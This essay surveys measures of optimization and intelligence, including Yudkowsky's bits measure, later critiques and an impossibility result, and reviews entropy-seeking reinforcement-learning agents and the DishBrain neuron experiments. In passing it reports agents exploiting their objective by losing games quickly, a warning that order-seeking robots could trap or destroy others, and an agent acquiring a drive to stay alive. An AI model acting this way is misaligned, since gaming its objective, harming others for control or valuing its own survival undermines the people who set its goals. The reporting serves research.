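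The probabilities in the second step come from a baseline, the distribution over outcomes expected if the system did nothing. Yudkowsky's first version counts outcomes, which is equivalent to using a baseline where all are equally likely. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle, so the designers hit an extremely small target, even though better cars are possible.

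Ranking the outcomes separates a controller with a perfect sensor from one whose sensor is always wrong, whereas measures based on entropy alone give both the same score. If 0 is the preferred value of the fair bit, a controller that produces 0 scores one bit of optimization power and one that produces 1 scores none.

In a follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the quantity as a kind of entropy relative to a preference ordering. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the position that saves the world removes one bit of entropy, which must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Physical entropy has not fallen overall, but the person at the switch prefers the result because they care about the world and not about the photon. Yudkowsky adds that if people cared about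 the waste heat as much as about everything else, the second law would stop them from improving anything.

### Working out what a system prefers

The measure needs a preference ordering, but systems rarely come with one. In reply to *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that with enough freedom in choosing the preferences, one could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. For example, whatever sequence 30 coin tosses produce, one could suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimization power to get it.

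Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences to a system is justified only if it shortens the total description of what the system does. Saying that a mind wanted this particular sequence of 30 tosses doesn't shorten the description, because stating the preference means spelling out the whole sequence. By contrast, the description gets much shorter if we say that the chess computer Deep Blue wants to win. An opponent can't predict its moves, but can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Deep Blue has won.

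A coin that always lands heads does not qualify either, since "it always lands heads" is already as short as a description can be. Talk of goals is useful when an observer can predict the result but not the steps leading to it. *Measuring Optimization Power* acknowledges that this depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention what the person wanted.

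Yudkowsky also claims that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. One reader objected that the strength of the evidence depends on what an optimizer would have done. Suppose every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that there is no optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it applies to detecting optimizers, not to the measure itself.

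### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than optimization power alone. Each adjective excludes something that would qualify if intelligence were measured only in bits.

The efficiency requirement excludes brute force. A program that checks a trillion possibilities will find the best of them and score about 40 bits without any insight into the problem. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution. It has produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot yet do, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by his estimate, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He expects engineers with the same time and number of trials would do far better.

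The requirement to work across domains excludes narrow skill. Beavers build good dams, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither can do much else. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also a 2008 post, Yudkowsky gives another reason not to judge a system within one domain. Plucking the opponent's queen off the board breaks the rules of chess, but outside a game such a shortcut may be creative, and a definition of intelligence should credit it.

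Neither adjective has a formula. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used. Hanson replied that this made little sense and proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output varies with each of several inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was naive. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both get the same ratio, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so a blind search with twice as many calculations could expect to gain one bit rather than 40.

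Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's proposal. Economists can add unlike inputs together because markets price them, but people have to set those prices and may set them foolishly. Some inputs, such as the thousand memories that go into an essay, have no market price. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Systems that use different resources might then be impossible to rank against each other.

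### Easy tasks with enormous scores

A reader named Toby asked for the scores on two tasks. The first is to produce ten million binary digits in which no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce ten million binary digits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less. Yet the second task calls for much more of what people mean by intelligence, while a few lines of code can do the first.

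Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the solution immediately. A mind that could not see it, and that learned only whether each attempt had passed or failed, would find the constant string harder to hit than the song. Another reader answered that this changes the task. If the mind also learns how close each attempt came, the constant string is again easier.

Shane Legg, who had by then published his own measure of intelligence with Hutter, made the general point in a comment on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or a misleading one. For example, if the task is to find the point closest to the origin, one can raise the score as much as one likes by enlarging the space, without making the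 task any harder. Yudkowsky answered that people were conflating the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted on it and the intelligence of whatever solved it. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked, but the machine still had to steer each game to a win. Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that a very simple program on modest hardware could get a massive score and would clearly not be a "powerful mind".

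Legg's objection to raw bits is correct. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence can avoid it because a program that only finds the origin is not cross-domain, but the definition has no formula for being cross-domain.

In his reply, Yudkowsky points out that people judge difficulty from a human baseline, giving credit only for what goes beyond what they find obvious. He thinks this is one reason people used to say that AI had made no progress. A program that fell short of the obvious human solution seemed to have achieved nothing, however improbable its result was by chance. He compares using IQ as a general measure of intelligence to the Wright brothers designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon. But he also requires that a definition should not stray too far from the impressive things people do, and should not give a high score to something that couldn't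 build a wooden wagon. His proposal therefore doesn't measure intelligence against human ability, but it still uses human achievements to help judge whether the measure is a good one.

### Money, passwords and a coin

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. Another reader noted that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs makes him less intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that it makes him less powerful, and said that if he could still shape the world as he wanted without limbs, he must be very intelligent. Dividing by resources was meant to account for this difference, since arms and money are resources and a system that achieves the same with fewer of them is more intelligent.

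The next case is harder to deal with in this way. A village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can. His advantage consists entirely in actions that he can think of and Einstein can't, rather than in strength or status. If the password counts as a resource, so does Einstein's knowledge of physics, and it is then hard to say what is left of his intelligence. Requiring success in many domains doesn't help much, since money is useful in most of them. Varying the circumstances would help, because the idiot would lose his advantage if the account were at another bank, while Einstein would still be good at physics.

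In a third case, a highly capable system gets a low score because its goal is easy to achieve. An AI wants only that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The baseline probability of that is at least one half, so the AI can never score more than one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy) to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

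Yudkowsky's account contains a possible answer, because he allows that one can judge how well a device solves an intermediate problem without knowing what the device is ultimately for. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could recognize them as an excellent way to carry electricity. The Dyson sphere is likewise an extremely improbable solution to the problem of capturing starlight, and would score highly if that were the goal examined. The score then depends on which of the AI's intermediate goals the examiner chooses.

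### Convergence and code length

In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting configurations into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. For example, builders who lose a delivery of bricks order more and still finish the house. Yudkowsky had similarly described an optimization process as one that squeezes the future into a particular region across a range of starting conditions.

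Flint's account has two advantages over counting bits. An observer can find the target set by watching where the system ends up, without knowing its preferences beforehand. A lucky success also doesn't count, because the system has to succeed from many starting points. But the account is a test of whether a system is optimizing, not a measure of how intelligent it is, and even a marble in a bowl meets its conditions.

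John Wentworth's account also uses bits but starts from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that reflects how strongly the system prefers it. Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't include the strength of preferences, so a system that reaches the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

Wentworth assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An efficient code for these probabilities gives better outcomes shorter descriptions, because they are assigned higher probabilities. A system that maximizes its expected utility therefore also minimizes the average length of the outcome's description.

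The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that it does not provide a measure. Suppose someone assigns tea a utility of 0 and coffee a utility of 1. Tea then has a probability of 1/3 and coffee 2/3, and coffee's description is one bit shorter. If the same person assigns tea 0 and coffee 10, coffee's description is 10 bits shorter. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. The number of bits that one action gains over another is the difference in their expected utility, so it depends on the unit chosen.

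The review also tries measuring each utility relative to the worst outcome's. This removes the dependence on the unit, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome cannot happen. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, reaching the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises the score to 1.58 bits.

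### Choosing the baseline

Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem with units because it uses only a ranking of outcomes, but it depends on the baseline. The system that reached the second best of eight outcomes scored 2 bits because all eight were equally likely. If one of the top two would have happened half the time anyway, the score would be 1 bit. If one of them would have happened only once in 1,024 times, it would be 10 bits.

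A well-chosen baseline can solve the problem of the freezing pond. If the baseline treats every arrangement of the water molecules as equally likely, and somebody prefers ice, each gram that freezes scores about 10²³ bits. But if the baseline is what water normally does on a cold night, freezing is almost certain and the score is close to zero. Flames and hurricanes also score low against a baseline of what normally happens. The measure can therefore separate intelligence from the order that physics produces unaided, provided that someone can say what physics alone would have produced.

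Choosing the baseline is difficult when the system being measured is itself part of the physics. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't predict the turns, but she is confident that they will arrive. If the baseline has the friend turning at random at every junction, reaching the airport is very improbable and the friend scores highly. If the baseline is what the visitor actually believes, arriving is nearly certain and the friend scores almost nothing. To get the high score, she has to remove the friend's skill from her picture of the world while leaving the car, the roads and the traffic in place. She can do that only if she already knows which part of the world is the driver. The measure can therefore help confirm that something is an optimizer, but it is less useful for finding one.

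Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued over whether this makes optimization a matter of opinion. One objected that people who understand an algorithm can predict its output, so by this measure they should call that output less optimized than people who don't understand it would. The reply was that the measure is based on how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, whatever anyone actually believes. That answers the objection as stated, but "no optimizer" could mean, for example, that the computer is switched off, prints random digits or runs a slightly worse program, and each of these gives a different score.

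Another reader observed that finding a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline can reflect this, because tacos are less likely to turn up in deserts. But this reader argued that working out how likely things are to happen by default is nearly the whole problem of explaining why one task is harder than another.

### An impossibility result

The review ended without a satisfactory measure, and the search produced a negative result in August 2023. The result applies to a finite set of outcomes, a baseline, a utility function and an action that changes the probabilities of the outcomes. A measure of the optimization in the action should meet six conditions:

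1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by how likely each is.

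Some measures meet all six conditions, but each is just the expected gain in utility over the baseline, expressed in some unit, such as the difference in utility between two particular outcomes. The hope was to find a quantity that relates to utility as Shannon's information relates to probability, and that reveals something utility alone doesn't. The impossibility therefore depends on a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be interesting and not behave strangely. The proof doesn't rule out that a measure with a cleverly chosen unit could meet this condition too.

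Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. Under the fourth, an action that changes nothing should score zero, but with eight equally likely outcomes, a system that acts at random scores about 1.09 bits on average because it sometimes does well by luck. An example with three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, shows how the measure fails the fifth condition. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a system that gets the best and worst outcomes half the time each has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

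One could instead give up the sixth condition and keep the other five. Scott Garrabrant proposed scoring an action by the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A controller that sets a fair bit to the preferred value 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits, and one that leaves the bit alone scores zero. But a controller that succeeds every time gets an infinite score, because no finite disturbance of this kind turns an even chance into a certainty.

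The fifth condition is also open to question. Someone who wants money may earn more from a menial job than from successfully robbing a person at gunpoint. The condition gives the job the higher score, even though the robbery may be harder to carry out. Accepting the condition requires first deciding whether a measure of optimization should reward results or difficulty, which the theorem does not address.

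### Rare but valid futures

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, replaces preferences with validity. A future counts towards a system's intelligence if it is rare under the baseline and also valid, which may mean physically possible for a gas, viable for an organism or coherent for a sentence. Let δ be the baseline probability of a set of rare, valid futures, and let P be the probability of that set once the system acts. The rare-valid lift is

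I = (P − δ)/δ

If a system raises the probability of reaching the set from one in a million to one in a thousand, its lift is 999. If it is certain to reach the set, its lift is 1/δ − 1, and log₂(I + 1) equals log₂(1/δ), which is Yudkowsky's optimization power for a target of the same size. Lift requires somebody to specify which futures are valid, whereas Yudkowsky's measure requires knowing which ones the system prefers.

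The paper's main theorem links lift to knowledge. Chattopadhyay supposes that a system simulates the future and marks the futures it means to make more likely. Fidelity is the fraction of the rare, valid set that the system has marked, weighted by baseline probability. If the system can multiply the probability of a marked future by no more than some factor α, its lift cannot exceed (α − 1) times its fidelity. With a factor of 100 and a fidelity of 0.5, the limit is 49.5. A companion theorem shows that if the system can act effectively on the futures it has marked, a fidelity close to 1 brings its lift close to the maximum its powers of action allow. Chattopadhyay concludes that high intelligence requires a system to simulate a world that contains itself.

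The theorems don't support such a strong conclusion. The first assumes that the system cannot raise the probability of any valid future it has not marked, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. It therefore doesn't apply to a system that blindly makes such futures more likely. Fidelity also doesn't depend on whether the simulation includes the system itself. A system that marked every possible future would have perfect fidelity, although Chattopadhyay penalizes false targets in a separate calculation.

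Chattopadhyay places several kinds of system on one scale.

| System | Basis of the estimate | Rare-valid lift |
|---|---|---|
| Passive matter | Follows the baseline | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | Assumed to multiply the probability by 2 to 100 | 1 to 99 |
| Controller acting in 7 to 10 stages | Assumed to double the probability at each stage | 127 to about 1,020 |
| Maxwell's demon with 100 particles | Sorting by speed | 70 to 2.4 × 10⁹ |
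| GPT-5 writing text | Counts of sentences, adjusted for entropy | 6.25 × 10¹³ |
| Expert human writing text | Counts of sentences | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maxwell's demon in 1 mm³ of air | Sorting by speed | 10^(4.5 × 10¹⁴) to 10^(2.3 × 10¹⁵) |

The demon in a cubic millimetre of air is so far ahead because it applies one simple rule to an enormous number of molecules. In a cubic centimetre, it would apply the same rule to a thousand times as many, and the exponent would be a thousand times larger. The same happens with the constant string of ten million digits, where lengthening the string raises the score without making the task harder. Chattopadhyay describes the demon's figures as local estimates that do not account for measurement, memory and erasure. The rows also use different baselines, the normal behaviour of a gas for the demon and a random choice among valid English sentences for the writers,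 so the table does not show that sorting molecules takes more intelligence than writing.

### The gap between GPT-5 and a human writer

The two writers share a baseline, and the table gives the human a lift eight times that of GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. Chattopadhyay estimates that there are about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words. The target is the set of exemplary sentences, those with literary force, originality or similar qualities. Chattopadhyay guesses that there are ten million of them, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. A random interpretable sentence therefore has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being exemplary.

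Chattopadhyay then sets the expert human's chance of writing an exemplary sentence to 1, by considering only a human process that produces such sentences. The human score is the first estimate divided by the second, calculated without using any person's writing. The target is also a human canon, so human taste defines success.

GPT-5's score is based on estimates of the entropy of text, and nobody judged whether any of its sentences were good. Chattopadhyay estimated the entropy of 197 long pieces of GPT-5 prose and 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. The averages were 0.74 and 0.77 bits per character, respectively. Over a sentence of 100 characters, the difference of 0.03 adds up to 3 bits, so Chattopadhyay sets GPT-5's chance of writing an exemplary sentence at one eighth (1/2³) of the human's.

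The factor of eight is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The median for the Gutenberg books is 0.78, and using medians instead of averages makes the factor 16. Assuming 50 characters per sentence makes it about 3, and assuming 200 makes it 64. With so many texts, the difference between the averages is probably not a sampling accident, but it is small compared with the variation among human books. Their standard deviation is 0.12 bits per character, so by the same formula a book one standard deviation below the human average would score 4,096 times lower than the average book. Chattopadhyay advises reading the raw scores only to the nearest order of magnitude, and a factor of eight is less than one order of magnitude.

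The formula also fails for any writer whose prose has higher entropy than the average Gutenberg book. The human's chance of success is already 1, so such a writer's would be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. It would be 4,096 for a book one standard deviation above the average, and about 2 to the power of 398 for a program that typed letters and spaces at random. Chattopadhyay warns elsewhere in the paper that making a language model's output more random may raise its entropy but make the text incoherent, yet in the estimate for GPT-5, higher entropy means a better chance of writing well.

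## Experiments with agents that lower or raise entropy

If intelligence consists in making order, an agent whose only goal is order should behave intelligently. Several research groups have built such agents to test this. Most of the agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Programmers usually choose a reward that suits the task, such as points in a game, but in these experiments the reward depends on entropy. Some agents had to lower entropy and others had to raise it, and both kinds have shown behaviour that looks skilled.

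### Rewarding familiarity

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested agents that try to keep what they encounter predictable. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. In each episode, meaning one run of a game or simulation, the program does the following after every action:

1. It observes the new state, s.
2. It calculates how probable s is under a model of the states it has already met in the episode.
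3. It receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward, r = log p(s), so familiar states earn more.
4. It adds s to the model.

If the model is accurate, the average of −log p(s) is the entropy of the states the agent visits, so the agent gets more reward by lowering that entropy. The agent also has access to the model's parameters, so it can learn that a surprising move now may lead to states that will soon become familiar.

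One test used a small version of Tetris, with a board four cells wide and ten high and pieces of three squares each. The model records how often each cell has been full. If a cell has been full 5% of the time, leaving it empty adds ln 0.95, or −0.05, to the reward, while filling it adds ln 0.05, or about −3. New pieces keep falling, so the agent can keep the board looking as it usually does only by completing rows, which then disappear. After 3,000 epochs, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Two comparison methods rewarded novelty, and their agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks and played worse as training went on. The estimated entropy of the board was 17.1 under random play, 18.6 for one of the novelty-seeking agents and 5.2 for the SMiRL agent.

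In two scenarios from the video game *Doom*, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. The novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off, since the many ways to fall provided novelty.

SMiRL did less well when low-surprise states were hard to find. In a maze full of pursuing enemies, it did not explore enough to reach a room the enemies could not enter. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it found the room, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

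These successes depended on the choice of environment. Berseth and colleagues picked what they call unstable environments, where disorder grows unless the agent counters it. They expected poor results in most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts. In *River Raid*, the SMiRL agent had a slightly higher estimated entropy than random play, 274.9 against 269.1.

The researchers also had to change *Doom* and *Tetris* because the objective favoured losing quickly over playing well. In *Doom*, dying quickly returned the agent to the familiar opening scene, so they made it invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, the agent could lose quickly by stacking every piece in the same tower, which has low entropy, so they made a loss clear the board without ending the episode. This was less of a problem for the humanoid, which still learned to avoid falls on the cliff and the pedestal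 when episodes had a fixed length.

Another experiment shows that the objective does little to determine which kind of order the agent makes. Before play began, the researchers filled the model's memory with a Tetris board they chose, such as a checkerboard. The agent then steered the real board towards that pattern. A nearly empty board is useful in Tetris, but the agent normally prefers it only because the game starts with one and the agent can keep returning to it.

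### Free energy and the dark room

SMiRL borrows from the free-energy principle, the theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston on which Erden's definition of intelligence also draws. An organism that tries to keep its observations unsurprising cannot calculate surprise directly, because any observation could have many hidden causes. Friston proposes that it lowers a quantity that is never less than the surprise, called variational free energy:

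F = −log₂ p(o) + D(q ‖ p(z|o))

The first term is the surprise of the observation o. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the organism believes about the hidden cause z and what it should believe given o.

Suppose an animal thinks its burrow's entrance is equally likely to be open or blocked. It expects a draught with probability 0.9 if the entrance is open and 0.1 if it is blocked. It then feels a draught. The overall probability of a draught was one half, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the animal does not change its belief about the entrance, its free energy is 1.74 bits. If it becomes 90% confident that the entrance is open, its free energy falls to 1 bit, and no further change in belief can lower it.

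Acting can lower later surprises, but the example so far gives the animal no reason to block the entrance. Once the animal knows the entrance is open, a draught surprises it no more than still air would in a blocked burrow. The reason has to come from the expectation of good conditions, such as warmth, that Friston's theory builds into the animal's model.

Critics of the theory raise the dark-room problem. An agent that only avoids surprise could find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising. Few people would call that agent intelligent.

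In 2012 Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise depends on the agent's model. A person expects to eat, move about and see other people, so sitting hungry in the dark would soon be very surprising. This answers the objection for people and other animals, but only because their goals are already in the model as expectations. Berseth and colleagues note that many artificial systems built on Friston's theory likewise encode the task's reward as a prior expectation. The principle may explain how an agent pursues its goals, but the goals come from evolution or a programmer.

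Another reply is that the agent should consider the surprise it can expect later, which gives it a reason to gather information now. It would then explore the room, but once it learned that the room was empty and always would be, it would again need some other reason to leave.

SMiRL answers that a quiet room rarely stays undisturbed, so an agent has to build one or fight its way to one. The safe room in the maze is such a dark room. The agent needed skill to reach it, but once it is inside, the objective gives it no reason to do anything more.

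### Agents modelled on Maxwell's demon

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, included a dark room in their simulated world to see which agents would hide in it. This room is the left half of the world and is empty. In the right half, particles move until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. The larger version has five particles in a world of 15 × 15 cells, and the agent sees a patch of 5 × 5 cells. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

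The SMiRL agent, which tries to make its observations familiar, often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them, but left them moving. The researchers' own agent found the particles and stopped them.

Rhinehart and colleagues' agent differs from SMiRL because its reward depends on its beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it cannot see. It gains nothing by hiding from moving particles, because a particle's position becomes more uncertain the longer it is out of sight. A tagged particle stays where it is, so the agent can look elsewhere and still know its position. They informally compare the agent to Maxwell's demon, which must also gather information before it can make order. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives one exact version of this connection, showing that the information a controller gathers limits how much extra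 order it can make.

The reward is not purely for order, however. It has two parts:

r = E[log q̄(z)] + H(q)

Here q is the agent's current belief about the state of the world, and q̄ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The first part rewards beliefs that resemble earlier ones. The second part is the entropy of the current belief, so it rewards uncertainty and encourages the agent to explore.

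The second part changed the agent's behavior in an arena from *Doom*, where monsters approach an agent that can turn and shoot. An agent with only the first part shot the monsters it could see, then turned back and forth over the area it had just cleared. It therefore saw as few of the other monsters as possible, which was equivalent to staying in a dark room. The agent with both parts kept turning in one direction and shooting the monsters it found.

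Rhinehart and colleagues tested each method in 150 episodes after five million steps of training. Across three worlds, the two agents with the most control over their surroundings combined a reward for familiarity with a bonus for either uncertainty or new information. They had nearly as much control as a comparison agent that had privileged information about the world. Neither of the leading agents had lowering entropy as its only objective.

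The agents also needed help discovering what they could control. An agent that doesn't know about the particles has no uncertainty about them and no reason to leave the empty room. The researchers therefore trained a separate agent to explore wherever the model of the world was inaccurate, and used its experience to improve the model. This answers the dark-room objection in practice, but by adding curiosity to the drive for order.

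Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such agents could be dangerous. Several robots with this objective in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because each would be a source of uncertainty for the others. A robot near living things might learn to trap or destroy them for the same reason.

### Cultured neurons and Pong

The free-energy principle also makes a prediction about living cells, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues tested with a system called DishBrain (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). They grew about 800,000 mouse brain cells, or about a million human ones derived from stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Software linked the chip to a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle must meet a moving ball. The location and rate of pulses on eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position. Activity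 in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst on all eight electrodes. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the paddle should miss less often over time.

The main experiment compared 239 sessions with cultures that received information about the ball to three controls: 80 sessions on chips without cells, 42 in which cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and 38 in which random noise moved the paddle. Each session lasted 20 minutes. Only the cultures that received the information had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. By then they outperformed all three controls, although the human cultures had started out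 performing worse than the chips without cells.

In a further 486 sessions, the feedback after a miss varied. Cultures that received random pulses improved over time. Those that received silence and then a random restart did less well, and those for which the ball just bounced on did worst. Kagan and colleagues take this as support for the theory, because the cultures played better when the result of a miss was less predictable.

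The entropy of the cultures' own activity fits the theory less well. It was lower during play than at rest and rose after random pulses, as predicted, but it rose even more after silence, from which the cultures learned less. Kagan and colleagues conclude that minimizing entropy may be too simple to explain the behaviour, and they call their results supportive but not conclusive. They also suggest that regular pulses may stabilize the connections between neurons after a hit, while random pulses disrupt them after a miss, which could explain the improvement without reference to surprise. The learning was also short-lived, and the cultures seemed to start again with each new session.

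The researchers chose to deliver noise after a miss. The theory predicts that the neuron cultures would have learned to miss if the noise had followed a hit instead. Playing Pong well was therefore the researchers' goal, and the cultures at most avoided noise.

Critics objected more to the study's language than to its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, objected to the claim that a layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) admired the work but described the dishes' behavior as simple circuit responses.

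Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used the words in a technical sense. They defined "sentience" as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feeling. They added that there are at least 71 published definitions of intelligence and that their usage agrees with many of them. This defence is weak, because almost any adaptive system will satisfy some of those definitions. Both sides agreed that the field needs clearer terms.

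In a follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The team includes researchers from Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave the algorithms 70 rallies of training. The cultures did better on several measures of play. This is evidence that they learn from few examples, but such algorithms usually train for far longer. The comparison also doesn't test whether the cultures learn by avoiding surprise.

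### Keeping futures open

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from raising entropy, specifically the entropy of possible futures. They supposed that a system moves as if a force were pushing it towards states with more varied futures:

F = T ∇S(x, τ)

S(x, τ) is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow from state x over the next τ seconds. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

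*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the idea to groups of animals and treats every available future path as equally likely. On that assumption, an animal at a fork with eight possible paths to the left and two to the right will go left 80% of the time. An observer can therefore predict the animal's choice from the paths available on each side, without knowing its preferences.

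Wissner-Gross and Freer demonstrated the force in simulations. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. The pole can easily reach many other positions from there. In a test modelled on animal tool use, a disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. In a test of cooperation, two disks in separate compartments coordinated their movements to pull an object to where both could reach it.

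None of these simulations contained an explicit goal, but the programmers chose the objects, the walls and the narrow tube. The calculation also needs an accurate simulation of how everything will move, which an animal would have to learn. If the horizon τ were much shorter than the time needed to swing the pole up, the calculation would miss most of the benefit of doing so.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force should often be zero. Suppose time advances in small steps and the system receives a random push at each one. If the pushes are equally variable in every state, each step adds the same amount of entropy. A path of 100 steps therefore has the same entropy whether the pole begins upright or hanging. Since entropy does not rise in any direction, the force is zero.

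A wall can create a difference because it blocks some of the random movements of anything near it. Kappen also allows that a force could appear if the entropy were relative to some reference distribution, but notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify one. His objection shows that the published formula omits something the simulations' behaviour depends on, though the simulations may still have behaved as reported.

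The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* that intelligent creatures often give up options. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes rather than waiting to keep its choices open. People who marry restrict their futures deliberately, and that does not make them unintelligent. Marcus and Davis also thought the simulations were toy problems that came nowhere near supporting a general theory of intelligence. Their examples are strong evidence against the claim that intelligence consists in keeping options open, though doing so is often sensible for an agent that does not yet know what it will need.

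Counting possible futures has another weakness, which is that many of them may be outside the agent's control. A television showing static has an enormous number of possible next pictures, but a viewer cannot choose among them. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, counts only the differences an agent can make:

E = max I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the largest mutual information between the agent's actions A and what it later senses, S′, that any probability distribution over its actions can achieve. If five actions reliably lead to five different observations, empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It falls to 1.58 bits in a corner where only three observations are possible, and to zero in front of the static, where the agent's actions don't affect what it senses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows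 that one version of empowerment resembles a causal entropic force that counts only variation caused by the agent's own actions.

Seeking empowerment does not guarantee control in practice. In two of the worlds that Rhinehart and colleagues used in their experiments, an agent that sought empowerment looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did, but it did not learn to control them.

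### Movement for its own sake

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, give an agent the aim of keeping both its actions and the states that follow as varied as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. For a given path, the agent's reward is

R = Σ γᵗ [−α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)]

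The first term is large when the agent takes an action it rarely takes in that state, and the second is large when the action has an improbable result. The weights α and β set how much each term matters. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

An agent with this aim has a reason to stay alive. Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9, and the agent always has two actions that it chooses equally often. It receives a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, at each step, for a discounted total of 6.9 if it never dies. A dead agent has no more actions and receives nothing. The agent will spend some time on a dull but necessary task such as finding food, because a longer life offers more variety.

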